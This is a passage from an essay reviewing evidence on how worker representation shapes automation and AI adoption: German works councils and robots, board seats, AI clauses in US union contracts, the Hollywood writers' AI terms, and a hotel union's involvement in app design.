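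Working from home creates another difficulty, because agents like it and may avoid complaining or striking in case they lose it. Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim (2026) found that local unions had resisted employers using home working as a means of control, but "with uneven success".

Workers may not regard software as the main problem. For *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-centre workers in Britain and Greece. The workers worried about new technology, but they related it to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers, so a researcher who asked only about the software would miss much of this.

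### Robots and works councils

The best quantitative evidence on worker representation and automation comes from Germany. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers at these plants with similar workers at plants that had no robots. Each pair had the same sex, broad occupation and industry, and both or neither had a works council. The sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants. They then calculated:

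effect of a works council = effect of robots where there is a council − effect of robots where there is none

Workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs if their plant bought robots than if it did not, but only at plants with a council. Workers aged 55 and over gained most from councils. Three years after robots arrived at a plant without a council, these older workers were about 3 percentage points less likely to have any job.

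Works councils had no effect on average pay, which they have no right to negotiate directly, but they can influence a worker's pay grade. Among workers in routine manual jobs who stayed at their plant, pay was about 3.5% higher at plants with a council, because councils prevented pay cuts that happened at plants without one.

Outside options mattered here too. Councils helped people keep their jobs only where there were plenty of local jobseekers. Elsewhere, employers kept their workers anyway because replacements were hard to find.

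Findeisen and colleagues found no evidence that councils discouraged plants from buying robots. While the robots were arriving, the share of workers in training was 14.5 percentage points higher at plants with a council, compared with a gap of about 5 points beforehand. After the robots arrived, value added per worker was about 30% higher at plants with a council. The earlier gap was around 12% and could have been due to chance. These comparisons cover fewer than 300 plants, and the researchers call them descriptive. They suggest that a council doesn't have to slow a firm down, but they don't show that having one would make a firm 30% more productive.

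The results on jobs and pay are more convincing because the method removes any fixed difference between plants with and without councils, but it can't remove differences in how those plants would have responded to robots anyway. Plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive, and workers who organise a council might have resisted dismissals without one. The study also concerns robots, which threaten different jobs than chatbots do. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* project is now linking German company records to employer surveys to study AI, and describes the question as "largely unstudied".

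### Incumbents and applicants

Among plants that bought robots, total employment did not differ between those with a works council and those without. Plants with a council kept more of their existing workers, so they had fewer vacancies and hired fewer new people.

Applicants can't vote in works council elections, so councils understandably put existing staff first. That may still be the right choice, because a 58-year-old who loses her job may never find another, while a 25-year-old applicant can probably find work elsewhere. But the payroll studies suggest that AI has so far mainly affected young people looking for their first jobs. If councils respond to AI as they did to robots, they could make it even harder for this group to find work.

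Protecting some employees can also disadvantage their colleagues. In a later summary, Findeisen and colleagues report that works councils keep automation from increasing inequality partly by limiting pay rises for workers outside production.

### Seats on company boards

German law also requires many companies to give workers seats on their boards, and a change in that law allowed a cleaner test. Germany abolished the requirement for stock corporations formed after August 1994 but kept it for slightly older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* compares the two groups and finds that board seats had no effect on wages or on the share of the firm's profits that workers received. Investment was, if anything, higher with workers on the board.

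Workers' representatives are often in the minority on these boards, so the other members can outvote them. A works council can delay a dismissal until a court overrules the council, which probably helps a worker whose job is at risk more than board representation does. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a review of this research, also concludes that strong rights in the workplace may slightly raise pay and job security, possibly at the expense of people who don't yet work there, but it cautions that there is still little convincing evidence on these stronger rights.

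Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023), in *Contested Transparency*, studied more than 21,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation used more digital monitoring. Workers may accept monitoring more readily when their representatives can limit what managers do with the data. A researcher who only counted monitoring tools could therefore conclude that representation had failed, even where it had made the tools less harmful.

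### What union contracts say

In Germany, a growing number of works councils have negotiated agreements specifically about AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found four companies with such an agreement in 2024 and 31 in 2025. The two surveys covered partly different companies, but among the 160 that took part in both, the number rose from two to 12. However, only 35% of works councils took part in planning new technology, while 53% took part in introducing it. By the time many councils get involved, management has already made the main decisions.

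Nobody has comprehensive figures on what American union contracts contain, so Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, asked 1,634 union members about theirs. Of these, 38% reported at least one clause on automated management or surveillance. The most common, which 23% reported, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing such tools. Only 12% said they had the right to correct data about themselves.

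A further 42% didn't know whether they had any such clause, so even if everyone else answered correctly, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. Members were more likely to report a clause if their contract dated from 2021 or earlier (51%) than if it dated from 2024 or 2025 (36%). Many members probably misremember what is in their contracts, since it seems unlikely that unions have become worse at winning these clauses given how much attention AI now gets.

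Members who reported a clause also felt they had more say over technology. The difference was 1.03 points on a five-point scale, or 0.75 after adjusting for members' backgrounds, industry and union, according to the appendix from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The difference is large, but Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that the clauses caused it. People who already have influence at work are probably more likely to read their contracts, and so to report a clause.

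Clauses were about 7 percentage points more common where the union had prepared to strike, and also where it had invited members to bargaining sessions. This fits the idea that employers concede more to unions that can pressure them, although inviting members may just teach them what the contract says.

### Hollywood writers, 2023 and 2026

The contracts of American film and television writers offer a rare chance to see what happens to AI terms when they are renegotiated. Before the writers' 148-day strike in 2023, many feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire writers only to revise them, according to Harvard Law School's *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Revisions pay much less than original scripts, so a studio could have employed just as many writers and paid each less.

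The contract that ended the strike required companies to tell writers when material given to them was AI-generated, and barred companies from forcing writers to use AI. According to the union's summary (WGA, 2026), the next contract preserves all the 2023 protections and also requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

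This is a modest addition, because writers can't refuse the licence and aren't guaranteed payment. The union's priority in 2026 was its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs. The union won at least $321 million in extra contributions to the fund. Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three.

Screen Daily reports that the contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, and that the studios had asked for five. Ninety percent of voters approved it, but only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The low turnout could mean that writers were discouraged or that they had less to argue about. The contract's AI terms run until May 2030, and the technology could change a great deal by then.

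The union also depends on its members to find out whether studios keep to the contract. In Written By, it asks writers to report any AI they encounter on work the contract covers. Even if every studio complied, writers could still lose work, because the contract sets minimum pay for a script but doesn't oblige a studio to commission one. To find out whether the AI terms worked, researchers would have to track writers' total earnings and number of jobs as well as read the contract.

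### Unions and the design of software

Most of this bargaining starts after a developer has built the software, but some American unions are trying to get involved earlier. *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a project in which the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE worked with researchers from Carnegie Mellon and other universities. The room-assignment app they studied ranked rooms by guest priority and ignored the distance between them, although housekeepers often push carts weighing 200 pounds (about 90 kg) through very large buildings. The app made the work harder and could make it slower.

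Housekeepers helped to design alternatives, including features to stop managers from assigning too many rooms. After unions passed on housekeepers' complaints, many hotels reconsidered how much control housekeepers should have over the order of their work. The essay gives no figures on whether workloads fell, so the project is better evidence that workers can spot design faults than that doing so improves their jobs.

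Cooperation is easiest in cases like this, since a shorter route between rooms helps both the hotel and the housekeeper. They are more likely to disagree about how to use the time saved. If the better app lets her clean six rooms in the time she used to need for five, the hotel may want her to clean the sixth, while she may prefer to finish early.
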